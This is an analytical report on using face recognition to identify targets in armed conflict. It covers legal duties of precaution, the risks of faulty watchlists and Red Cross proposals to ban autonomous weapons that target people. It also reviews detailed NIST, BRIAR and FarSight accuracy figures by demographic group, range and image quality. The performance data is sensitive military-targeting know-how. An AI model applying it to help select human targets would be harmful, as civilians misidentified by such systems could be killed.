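Reliability limits the duty further, because using a system that is not reliable enough could itself break the law. Zwanenburg cites an example from the lawyer Daragh Murray in which an assessment before deployment finds the risk of false matches acceptable in daylight but not at night. A commander might then have to use the system during the day and stop using it after dark.

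The argument for a duty to use recognition is strongest when a match is an extra condition on an attack that the commander would otherwise order. Recognition can then prevent attacks without causing new ones, provided officers do not relax their other checks because they trust the software. In Kabul, for example, a face search might have identified the driver as an aid worker and stopped the strike, but only if the United States had his face on file and the drone had captured a good enough image. If a force instead uses recognition to find people to attack, each false match can lead to an attack that nobody would otherwise have planned, so a duty to check a proposed target's face does not imply a duty to search crowds for more targets.

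Such a duty could also encourage armies to enrol whole populations. Zwanenburg quotes the biometrics specialist William Buhrow, who recommends collection "at every possible point" of contact with local people, and notes that the United States collected three million fingerprints in Iraq. Boothby's version of the duty covers data that are reasonably available, which is less demanding than a duty to build a database. Other rules may restrict building one. In the Lieber Institute article, Andersin argues that compelling civilians to undergo face scans may breach Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing protected persons to obtain information. Zwanenburg also thought that reading arguable in an earlier post for the institute, *Biometrics on the Battlefield* (2020).

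### Perfect matches to a faulty watchlist

Andersin's main objection is that a match only identifies a person, so someone must still separately assess that person's legal status. Zwanenburg and the defenders of targeted killing agree that identity and status are different. They disagree with Andersin less about the law than about what armies are likely to do. The defenders assume that the assessment has already been done correctly. Andersin doubts that it will be thorough when software produces recommendations quickly and officers feel pressure to act on them. The outcome then depends on the watchlist, which can be wrong in several ways.

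An analyst may put someone who was never a fighter on a watchlist. Andersin cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for recommending human targets, flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. If such a person's photograph goes onto a watchlist, a perfect matcher will identify that person every time.

A listing can also become outdated. A man who commanded a unit in spring may have left it by autumn, while his photograph stays on the list because nobody was assigned to review it. The definition of a target can change too, even if the list stays the same. Andersin describes reports that Israeli forces widened their definition of a Hamas operative during the war. Such a change is a legal decision, but software applies it to everyone on the list at once, and an officer who sees the label "operative" may not know which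 definition it is based on.

The hardest error to detect is a wrong photograph in the right person's file. Suppose analysts have good evidence against a bomb-maker, but the picture in his file shows his cousin. When the cousin walks past a camera, the software correctly matches him to the picture. A human who compares the two images will confirm the match, because both show the cousin. Only independent information, such as the bomb-maker's address, telephone or known movements, could expose the mistake.

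Suppose a watchlist of 1,000 people contains 100 such errors: 40 people who were never fighters, 40 who have left their group, and 20 entries that carry a photograph of an uninvolved relative. If everyone pictured is equally likely to pass a camera, one match in ten will select a civilian, even with no false matches. The true proportion could be higher, because fighters hide and civilians who do not know they are listed have no reason to. If the 100 civilians pass cameras three times as often as the 900 fighters, they will account for 300 of every 1,200 matches, or 25%. A better algorithm will not help, because software that finds everyone on the list will find twice as many wrongly listed civilians as software that misses half.

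An ordinary accuracy test would not count any of these as errors, because it checks only whether two images show the same person. The legal duty to verify a target is wider, so an attacker who has checked only the face has not met it. Andersin suggests that the duty of constant care may also require states to keep their target lists and biometric data accurate before and throughout an operation. How that duty applies to biometric targeting systems is unsettled, but the suggestion makes sense, since a commander with minutes to decide cannot investigate how an entry got onto a list. The organisation that maintains the list can record the evidence for each entry, set review dates and remove people when the evidence no longer holds.

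A commander may reasonably rely on colleagues' work without repeating it, but this is hard to defend if the commander does not know what the list contains, who is allowed to add names to it, or when anyone last checked it.

### Whether weapons should target people at all

Because status is hard to judge, the Red Cross concludes more broadly that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), written for talks under a UN weapons convention, proposes treaty wording. The ban would cover autonomous weapons set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". A stored face seems to be such a profile, so the ban would probably cover a drone that attacks on a face match alone, however accurate its software.

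The ban would not cover every biometric attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it, which excludes software that only supports a human decision. A commander who sees a match and then orders a strike would therefore fall outside the ban. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, goes further and calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until they have agreed rules for it.

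According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Red Cross seeks bans on some autonomous weapons, namely those that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict. Its legal concern is that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. That may be possible for a weapon that attacks warships at sea, but a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

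An ethical objection would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake. A Red Cross expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Article 36 similarly objects to treating people en masse as objects for processing, and to systems that label them for the purposes of violence.

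The usual reply is that the law is neutral between technologies. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, past, present and future. On this view, a drone that recognises faces is subject to the same rules as a rifle, and the possibility of misuse does not make it unlawful, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The lawyers who defend face recognition in targeted killings add that the existing rules balance humanity against military necessity, so appeals to dignity should not decide what is legal. They also argue that a ban could lead to more deaths if the alternative to a precise drone is a larger attack.

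This argument is a good answer to the claim that such weapons are already unlawful in every case, but a weaker one to the Red Cross, which describes existing law as technology-neutral and presents the ban as an addition to it. States have already banned particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, despite these neutral rules. Whether to add another ban is a political choice. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument with no settled legal status.

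Each side accuses the other of relying on imaginary cases. Article 36 says that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm that civilians have suffered, while the defenders object to arguments based on fictional killer robots. In August 2026, The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that nobody was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people, so their supposed benefits have no track record. The harm that Article 36 cites comes mostly from systems that recommend targets to humans, so it is stronger evidence against careless human review than against autonomous weapons.

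Face recognition would meet part of the Red Cross's objection, because a weapon that seeks one enrolled commander is less likely to kill a random passer-by than one that attacks anyone carrying a rifle-shaped object. But recognizing the commander's face does not show whether they have dropped their rifle and are trying to surrender, in which case the law protects them from attack. To comply, the weapon would need another way to detect surrender or injury, or a human who could see either and stop the attack.

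## Laboratory tests on good photographs, and differences between groups of people

A face match cannot establish whether someone is a lawful target, and it is useless to an attacker if it identifies the wrong person. The best measurements of how often algorithms misidentify people come from NIST, which tests them on still photographs, most of them good. On good photographs, leading algorithms almost always find a person who is on the watchlist. The rate at which they confuse two strangers varies far more, and depends on the strangers' sex, age and country of birth.

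### How NIST tests an algorithm

Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs every algorithm on the same photographs, which it keeps hidden so developers cannot train on them. The tests are free and open to developers from any country. By February 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NIST measures performance but does not certify algorithms, so buyers decide what is good enough.

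The photographs come from police and immigration work. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) held 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, enough for a watchlist of 12 million. NIST also uses visa photographs, for which staff control the pose and lighting, and border photographs, in which travellers more often turn their heads or stand in bad light. A few tests use poor webcam pictures.

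Because developers score similarity on different scales, NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm reaches a chosen false alarm rate, such as 0.001. It then counts how many people on the watchlist the algorithm misses at that threshold.

### How often leading algorithms find the right person

Biometric Update reported in 2023 that the French company Idemia had matched 99.88% of mugshots correctly with 12 million people enrolled. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in NIST's mugshot searches, including searches of a list of the same size, but a first-place ranking does not show how often an algorithm errs.

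Even a hit rate such as 99.88% can mislead. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, advises buyers to ask whether a hit required the right person to come first on the list of candidates, how large the database was, and how many false matches the threshold allowed. At a threshold of zero, the hit rate would be almost perfect, but every stranger would trigger a false alarm.

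Miss rates have fallen quickly. Grother and colleagues show that algorithms from the American company Rank One Computing missed 31% of people in 2018 and less than 0.3% in 2023, with 1.6 million people enrolled and a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Grother (2026) described a test on pictures of himself. He enrolled a portrait from 2004 among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, from photographs taken as late as 2021, and even from one in which he had turned his head 90 degrees. Most of them failed on a few harder pictures. A test on one man proves little about everyone else, but an algorithm from 2014 would probably have failed on many of the same photographs. One 2014 algorithm gave two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, a score so low that almost half of all pairs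 of strangers would have scored at least as high.

According to Grother, face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited.

Algorithms have particular trouble recognising young people from old photographs. Grother reports that a Clearview AI algorithm dated February 2024 failed to recognise 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men from photographs taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. An army that took its watchlist from school or identity-card records would often have this problem, since many fighters are in their twenties.

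Grother's statement applies only to people who are in the database. That condition matters most for an attack, because most of the people in front of a military camera will not be on any list, and their safety depends on the false match rate.

### What NIST found in 2019 and what has changed since

NIST's main study of differences between groups, NISTIR 8280 (December 2019), tested whether, and by how much, algorithms perform differently on people of different sex, age and origin. To measure differences between countries, NIST took two sets of about 442,000 photographs each and compared every photograph in one set with every photograph in the other, which made about 195 billion comparisons. It then counted the false matches between people from each pair of countries, using a single threshold for each algorithm.

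False match rates were higher for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the oldest and youngest people, though results differed a good deal between algorithms. In searches, Black American women had the highest rates of false alarms. NIST's summary, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), also reported that algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces in one-to-one comparisons.

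Since then, misses have become rare enough that the gaps between groups are small in absolute terms. Grother and colleagues cite a competitive American algorithm that failed to match two photographs of the same person 0.16% of the time for people from the country with the lowest miss rate and 0.54% for people from the country with the highest.

False matches have not evened out in the same way. In July 2022 NIST divided each algorithm's error rate for its worst group by the geometric mean of its rates across all groups, an average that suits rates differing by powers of ten. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the result was nearly always between 1 and 2 for misses, but ran from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. Grother (2024) still listed false matches across groups as a problem that many developers had not solved.

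Some algorithms' false alarm rates differ much less between groups than others' do. In searches described in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Another kept every group within three times the East European women's rate. The watchlist had more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the first algorithm more chances to err, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

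### How far false match rates differ

Grother's 2026 slides break down the results for two one-to-one algorithms, one submitted by the Slovak company Innovatrics in March 2023 and the other by the Chinese company CloudWalk in December 2020. NIST set one threshold for each algorithm, at a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The table shows how often each algorithm wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. The figures are rounded, and some are converted from the logarithms on Grother's charts.

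| Country of birth | Innovatrics | CloudWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Iraq | 1 in 6,000 | not shown |
| China | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 76,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | not shown |

With the Innovatrics algorithm, a young Ghanaian man was about 15 times as likely as a young Polish man to match a stranger from his own country. (Another of Grother's charts gives 1 in 16,000 for the Polish men, which would make the gap about tenfold.) Kenyan men had about nine times the Polish rate, Indian and Chinese men about six times, and Iraqi men four times. Only the Chinese men, and only with the CloudWalk algorithm, had a false match rate below the nominal 1 in 33,000, so a commander who relied on that figure would underestimate the risk to everyone else in the table.

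Young men are the people an army is most likely to put on a watchlist, and they are among the easiest to tell apart. In Grother's figures, the Innovatrics algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. With the CloudWalk algorithm, women aged 20 to 35 had between 1.3 and 3.3 times the false match rate of men of the same age, depending on the country. Women over 65 had roughly 3 to 12 times the rate of the younger women. CloudWalk's highest rate among the six countries charted was about 1 in 150, for Indian women over 65.

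These age and sex differences matter more when a force's watchlist includes women, or older men such as political leaders and retired commanders. If everyone on the list is a young man, an old woman rarely resembles any of them closely enough to match.

### Why good photographs do not remove the differences

Misses and false matches have different causes. A miss happens when the light, the angle, the camera or the person's age has changed between two pictures of the same person. Even two perfect photographs can produce a false match if the network represents two people's faces as too similar.

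Much of the difference in misses comes from how the photographs are taken. According to Grother and colleagues, dark skin reflects less light, and many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, so a carelessly exposed picture of a dark-skinned person may lose detail the algorithm needs. Overexposure can do the same to pictures of fair-skinned people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. Better lighting, a camera that adjusts to the face, or a second attempt can correct these faults, at least where the operator controls the scene.

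Better photographs would do little to reduce false matches, which NIST attributes mainly to anatomical similarity. NIST explains the gaps between groups by differences in how scores are distributed. For some groups, an algorithm generally gives pairs of different people higher scores, so more of those pairs pass a fixed threshold. One likely reason is that a network trained on few faces from a region has had little training in separating them, and may place their templates close together.

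The two columns of the table support this explanation. Polish men fared about six times better than Chinese men with the Innovatrics algorithm and about 13 times worse with CloudWalk's. If Chinese faces were simply more alike than Polish ones, both algorithms should have done worse on them. Grother cautioned in 2019 that NIST had not studied cause and effect, and the test does not include either company's training images. Still, more varied training data is an obvious remedy to try.

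Training data may not fully explain the differences between groups. Even the CloudWalk algorithm wrongly matched pairs of Chinese women over 65 about 1 time in 5,100, some 15 times as often as pairs of young Chinese men. Either the training data also contained few old women, or their faces are harder for current networks to tell apart.

### Twins, brothers and sisters

Grother estimates that identical twins, whom algorithms almost always confuse, make up 0.5% of people in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, but they are more common than identical twins, at about 2.8% of people in West Africa, and more than half of the pairs are the same sex. In the tests with 12 million mugshots, twins and siblings are among the main sources of the remaining high-scoring false matches. Another source is clerical error. The same person sometimes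 appears under two names, and NIST then counts a correct match as false.

The software can also mistake one ordinary sibling for another. Mei Ngan, who runs these tests with Grother, enrolled her portrait among 12 million mugshots, and the team searched with a picture of her sister. Ten algorithms returned Ngan as the closest match. The match scores were low, so a strict threshold would have rejected her, but an analyst who had set the threshold to zero would have seen her name at the top of the list. Other pairs pass strict thresholds. In slides by Grother and colleagues, two leading algorithms gave one pair of siblings scores that strangers reach less than once in two million comparisons.

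Apple similarly tells its customers that the chance of a random person being able to unlock someone's phone with Face ID is about one in a million, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

People picked at random from a database are rarely related, so an average false match rate includes few comparisons between relatives. But when an attacker looks for a man at his family home, the people most likely to be there in his absence are his brothers, sons and cousins. If one of them answers the door, the rate measured on strangers is a poor guide to the chance of a false match. The family resemblance may also mislead a human who checks the match, so the attacker would need other information about which relative is there.

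### One threshold, unequal protection

A recognition system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because, as NIST points out, it cannot adjust itself to the person in the picture. But the same threshold can produce different false match rates for different groups. At the Innovatrics threshold, 24,000 comparisons between different young men would produce one false match if the men were Polish and about 15 if they were Ghanaian.

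Grother and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that limits false matches for the worst-affected group. Everyone then gets at least the intended protection, but misses increase in all groups. This is easier for an armed force operating in one country than for an airport, because the force can measure false matches on people from that country and set the threshold accordingly, instead of accepting a vendor's setting based on a worldwide average. A threshold chosen for the young men there would still leave women and older people less protected against false matches with each other.

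False alarms also depend on who is on the watchlist. Grother gives an example with a list of 100,000 people, 20,000 from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm never confuses members of different groups. Within the smaller group, its false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and within the larger group it is 1 in 10 million. Multiplying each rate by the number of people enrolled gives a false alarm rate of

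20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 for the smaller group, and

80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 for the larger.

If the operator searches for 1,000 unlisted people from each group, the smaller group gets 200 false alarms and the larger one gets eight. Cutting the smaller group's entries from 20,000 to 2,000 would reduce its false alarms to about 20 without any change to the software.

Real searches show the same pattern. For one algorithm in Grother's slides, about 1 in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not on the list returned another East Asian woman who was on it. For East European men, the figure was about 1 in 1,300. The list contained more than 94,000 East Asian women and about 17,000 East European men.

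A military watchlist is likely to be an extreme case, because the people on it and the civilians around them usually come from the same place. Suppose Polish troops in Iraq use the Innovatrics algorithm at NIST's threshold, with 500 young Iraqi men on the watchlist. If the algorithm searches one entry at a time, an unlisted Iraqi man of the same age has about an 8% chance of a false alarm. A Polish soldier who walks past the same camera has a chance of less than 0.2%, because false matches between Polish and Iraqi men are much rarer. Troops who tested the system on one another before deploying it would therefore see less than a fortieth of the false alarms it would produce among local men. A higher threshold would reduce both figures, but the test would still understate the false alarms among local men.

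### The industry's reply

Companies that sell face recognition object that reports of hundredfold differences cause alarm about very rare errors. In February 2020, the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* responded to the 2019 study with absolute error rates. Outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%. On American mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group defined by sex or race.

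This point is fair for one-to-one comparisons, because a ratio alone does not show how much danger anyone is in. Even the Ghanaian men's rate of 1 in 1,550 is only 0.06%. If a drone has followed a named man to his house and compares one face with one photograph, a false match with an unrelated stranger will be rare whatever the stranger's origin. A mistake in the intelligence that led the drone to the house may matter more than a large relative difference between two tiny risks.

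The argument is much weaker for searches, because small false match rates add up over a long watchlist. The association mentions an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men, which would produce a false alarm in about 12% of searches against a list of 500 Black men. A rate of 1%, the association's own yardstick, would produce a false alarm in 63% of searches against a list of only 100 people. Grother and colleagues name watchlists among the applications that unequal false match rates affect most, because nearly everyone whose face is checked is not on the list.

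The best algorithms show little difference between groups in misses, but whether they show a difference in false matches depends on which groups a company compares. Corsight, an Israeli company, announced in 2022 that its false match rates were equal for Black and white men and women. In NIST's table that July, the company's worst group had a false match rate about 20 times its average. Both results can be correct, because NIST also divides people by age and by more regions of birth. An army would need figures for the people among whom it intends to fight, and a company's comparison may not include them.

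Overall accuracy cannot replace those figures. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from March 2026, lists Innovatrics and CloudWalk among the developers of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms. That ranking is based on missed matches at a fixed overall false match rate, so an algorithm can lead it even if its false matches are spread very unevenly between groups. The companies may have narrowed the gaps since the versions that Grother charted.

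The algorithm that kept every group within a factor of three is the best support for the industry's case, but it also has a legal consequence. If algorithms with smaller differences between groups are on the market and NIST publishes the test results for free, an armed force can feasibly check those results before it buys. A state that fielded one of the worst performers on a population where NIST had already reported high false match rates would struggle to argue that it had taken every practicable precaution.

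### From the laboratory to the battlefield

NIST's tests cover only the algorithm, using photographs that have already been taken. They do not count faces that a camera fails to capture or mistakes people make when reviewing a match. The subjects are mostly visa applicants, travellers and people under arrest, who stood in front of a camera at close range. A drone's image of someone crossing a street below is smaller and worse, which can increase false matches as well as misses.

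The tests also cover a narrower range of people than an army might need. NIST's search test divides adults into eight groups, by sex and by region (Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia). The South Asian group includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, but none of the regions covers the Middle East. NIST's one-to-one charts include Iraq and Iran. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it has no finer information, so a figure for one country may hide large differences between its communities. Those differences could matter a great deal in a civil war fought along ethnic lines.

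An army may not have the software that NIST tested. Developers submit prototypes to NIST, scores and thresholds can change between versions, and a customer who skips updates may still be running an older, less accurate algorithm. The test result for a company's latest entry is evidence about a fielded system only if the system uses that version at a comparable threshold.

Grother and colleagues describe two further kinds of test that could fill some of these gaps. In a scenario test, volunteers walk through a mock-up of the real setting, including the camera, the lighting and the human operator. But cost and time limit such tests to hundreds of people, so they cannot measure a false match rate of 1 in 24,000 with much confidence. In an operational test, the tester observes the system in actual use, but does not know who the impostors are and may never find out. A passenger wrongly stopped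 at an airport can produce a passport and correct the record, but after an air strike there may be nobody left to do so, and an attacker who believes the match will count the strike as a success.

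## Tests at long range, from drones and with poor images

Cameras on drones and watchtowers seldom capture the kind of portrait on which face recognition algorithms work best, because the people in view are far away, moving and looking elsewhere. With a powerful lens, the best algorithms can still recognise faces at 300 metres. But in tests that included drones and distances of up to a kilometre, the strongest system with detailed published results missed from about a third to more than two-thirds of the people on its watchlist. Poor images can also increase false matches, though there is less evidence about these.

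### How distance, angle and light cause misses

Grother calls the range of conditions in which face recognition should work the "capture envelope". These conditions include head angle, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, image compression and anything that covers the face. One of his slides allows the head to tilt sideways by only 8 degrees and to turn or nod by only 5. These limits are not sharp, since the algorithms he tried on his own photographs worked at much steeper angles. But a drone's picture tends to have several faults at once, and an algorithm that works with a small face or a steep angle may fail when a picture has both.

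With a fixed lens, doubling the distance to a face halves its width and height in the image, which leaves a quarter of the pixels. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, measured this effect with 70 volunteers who walked towards a camera. The average face filled 450 by 520 pixels at 3 metres, but only 18 by 22 at 100 metres, with about four pixels between the pupils. A zoom lens raised the size at 100 metres to 210 by 250.

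A long lens shows only a small area, so the operator must already know roughly where to look, and it magnifies every vibration of the aircraft. At long range, light passes through more turbulent air, where warmer and cooler pockets bend it unevenly and distort the face differently in each frame. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, so a walking person blurs. From above, the forehead or the brim of a cap can hide the eyes, and a high sun leaves them in shadow. Each of these faults lowers the match score between the image and the person's own stored photograph, often below the threshold for a match.

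Komaty and colleagues tested four algorithms on their volunteers, whom they had enrolled using mobile phones, as a border agency might. With the zoom lens, the algorithms failed to match only 0.4% to 2.5% of the pictures, but the volunteers had stopped and faced the camera for several seconds. Without zoom, from ground level, the best match rate was about 80%, which required ten enrolled images and 40 video frames of each person. From a third-floor window without zoom, the algorithms did little better than guessing. When each algorithm's threshold was set so that its rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, those rates were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

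The lens therefore mattered more than the distance. The choice of algorithm also mattered, and results on good photographs were a poor guide to which to choose, so an army that picked its drone software from a ranking based on portraits could pick the wrong one. The largest of the four networks did best on the zoomed pictures and worst on those taken from the third floor, while the smallest was one of the best two on the tiny faces seen from the ground.

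### NIST's test of faces in video

NIST first ran its Face in Video Evaluation in 2015, when sixteen companies submitted 36 algorithms. Its report, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, concluded that recognition was much harder in video of such subjects than in portraits, partly because software must first find the faces. In 2024, NIST repeated the evaluation with 31 algorithms from 11 developers and included the old footage, so the results show nine years of progress. The table gives the miss rates that Hom and colleagues reported for the best algorithm on each set of footage.

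| Footage | People on the watchlist | Length of footage | False matches allowed | Misses, 2015 | Misses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
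| News video | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large in every row. News video remained the hardest because the celebrities in it often turn their heads and their enrolled photographs were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. Such photographs are closer than passport portraits to what an intelligence agency might hold on a militia leader.

The figures also somewhat overstate the technology's performance, because the best algorithm in one row may not be the best in another, and a buyer must choose one before knowing the results. Only 50 actors appeared in the concourse footage, so a few people who were unusually easy or hard to recognise could have shifted the result. NIST could count false matches in the 2015 footage but could not calculate a false alarm rate per passer-by, because nobody knew how many people the footage showed.

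The 2024 test added video taken at 300, 650 and 1,000 metres, in weak and strong turbulence. NIST searched it against a watchlist of 48,000 people, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1%. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Accuracy also varied widely between algorithms. The subjects cooperated and the camera had a long lens. Someone walking away, or filmed by a smaller camera from the same distance, would probably be harder to recognise.

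Hom and colleagues expected a public report by the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026, NIST's web page for the test, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), still listed only a planned date. In *Biometric Recognition* in June 2026, Xiaoming Liu, who helped build one of the tested systems, was still citing a NIST briefing from February 2025. The public therefore has charts and summary findings but no full report. An army could learn more, because NIST sent each developer a report card on its own algorithms, which a buyer can ask to see.

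### BRIAR and the FarSight system

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsors a programme called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). According to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), BRIAR aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through atmospheric turbulence, or from drones and towers at downward angles of more than 20 degrees. Lars Ericson, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, that civilian uses of biometrics rarely involve either long range or steep angles.

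Algorithms trained on clear photographs did much worse on earlier collections of surveillance and drone images, such as DroneFace. Those collections lacked BRIAR's range of conditions. BRIAR's footage was filmed from up to 1,000 metres away and at viewing angles of up to 50 degrees, some of it from drones at altitudes of up to 400 metres. The programme ran for four and a half years and began with seven full teams, two of which reached the final phase.

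One of the finalists, led by Michigan State University, built FarSight. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One detector locates bodies and faces, and a second checks the results because the first sometimes misidentified objects such as traffic cones as people. A tracker then follows each person from frame to frame. Another network is designed to correct the distortion that turbulence causes in images of the face. Three more networks produce separate templates for the face, gait and body shape, and a final stage combines their scores, giving less weight to a trait that the camera recorded badly.

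The team tested FarSight on 424 people who were not in its training data, using 1,619 tracks from video taken at long distances or from elevated positions, including drones. The team used two watchlists of about 880 people, each containing about half of the 424 and several hundred others. A face counted as visible if the head was at least 20 pixels tall. The table shows the miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

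| Trait | Misses, face visible | Misses, face not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait alone | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape alone | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three combined | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Gait recognition was about as accurate whether or not the face was visible, so gait was the best single trait when the face was not. Combining the traits helped in both cases, but the system still missed nearly half of the listed people when their faces were visible and more than two-thirds when they were not. The first version of FarSight had missed 79.2% with faces visible and 91.1% without.

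FarSight did much better in the same test when it only had to place the right person among the 20 closest candidates, succeeding 95.5% of the time with the face visible and 91.0% without. Such a list would be useful to an analyst with time to investigate 20 names, but an attacker cannot act on it. This version of the test also did not measure how FarSight handles strangers, because everyone in it was on the watchlist. Results for one-to-one comparisons, which resemble confirming a target whom other intelligence has already located, fell in between. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FarSight missed 16.9% of people with the face visible and 35% without.

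NIST tested FarSight's face recognition separately on the same kind of footage, with a single frontal photograph of each person on the watchlist. Again at a false alarm rate of 1%, FarSight missed 32%, two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%, and the other BRIAR finalist missed 54%. FarSight may have benefited from training on other volunteers from the same government collections, though the other finalist also took part in the programme and did no better than the stronger commercial system.

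FarSight did better in NIST's test, with one photograph per person, than in its developers' own test, where the watchlist held an average of about 90 photographs and 12 videos of each person. Liu and colleagues explain that NIST's watchlist contains good pictures resembling mugshots, while the developers' watchlist better represents uncontrolled enrolment. NIST's watchlist was also shorter, at about 560 people. As a precaution, an army may find it more practical to obtain a better photograph of the target than a better drone.

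Software that repairs images helped only a little. In an earlier version of the BRIAR test, correcting turbulence reduced FarSight's misses on faces from 52.4% to 49.9%. Liu and colleagues warn that such software can also invent facial features, making the person look like someone else. They trained theirs to avoid this, but a commander who receives a sharpened picture should know that the software may have added some of the detail.

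The system also needs a lot of computing power. On a server with eight graphics processors, it handled seven frames a second of high-definition video, or about three frames a second of sharper 4K video. A small drone could not carry that server, so it would have to transmit its video or use simpler software, to which these error rates would not apply.

### Whether results from 2026 are better

*FusionAgent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the same group, improves on FarSight's way of combining traits. It uses a language model that can interpret images to choose recognition networks for each clip. If a man has his back to the camera, for example, it can leave out the face network, whose score would be noise. In tests on three collections of images and video, again at a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed 10.1%, 50.0% and 58.6% of people, compared with 13.9%, 72.4% and 69.8%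 for FarSight's method of combining scores.

The lowest figure comes from a collection in which faces are often clearly visible. In the other two, which resemble ordinary surveillance footage, a face network used alone missed about 99% of people. Zhu and colleagues did not report results on BRIAR footage, so FarSight's 2025 figures still appear to be the most recent detailed ones for drones and very long distances. The new method also does worse in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers trained it on the collection with clear faces and tested it on one of the others, its miss rate rose from 50.0% to 60.3%. A small amount of training on the new images lowered the rate to 53.5%.

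Developers expect these errors to keep falling. ROC (2024), formerly Rank One Computing, said that error rates on difficult images were "almost certainly" still declining exponentially. As evidence, it cited several algorithms that could match a frontal photograph to a profile photograph about 95% of the time in a database of 1.6 million people, though it acknowledged that these were mugshots, which are a controlled case. FarSight's record supports the general claim that errors are falling. According to Xiaoming Liu's slides, its face network placed the right person among the first 20 candidates in 63% of searches in December 2022 and 83% in August 2024.

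A miss rate from 2025 may therefore be out of date by the time an army buys a system, but the army would need new tests before assuming that accuracy had improved. ROC itself suggested repeating the tests when it asked NIST to make the video evaluation permanent.

### When a poor image matches the wrong person

Down to a certain quality, poor images mostly cause misses, and a system that fails to recognise anyone gives an attacker no match to act on. Below that quality, strangers can start to match. Grother shows that a comparison involving a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high score, and that false matches at a given threshold then become more common. Turning the head away from the camera can also raise the rates of both misses and false matches.

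A likely explanation is that the software has to stretch the small picture to the network's fixed size. A 32 by 24 pixel picture has only about 6% of the pixels in a 112 by 112 square, so the software estimates the rest from neighbouring pixels. The network was trained mainly on clear faces, so it may produce similar templates for any two smooth, featureless ovals. The score would then reflect shared features of the images, such as blur or pose, more than any likeness between the people.

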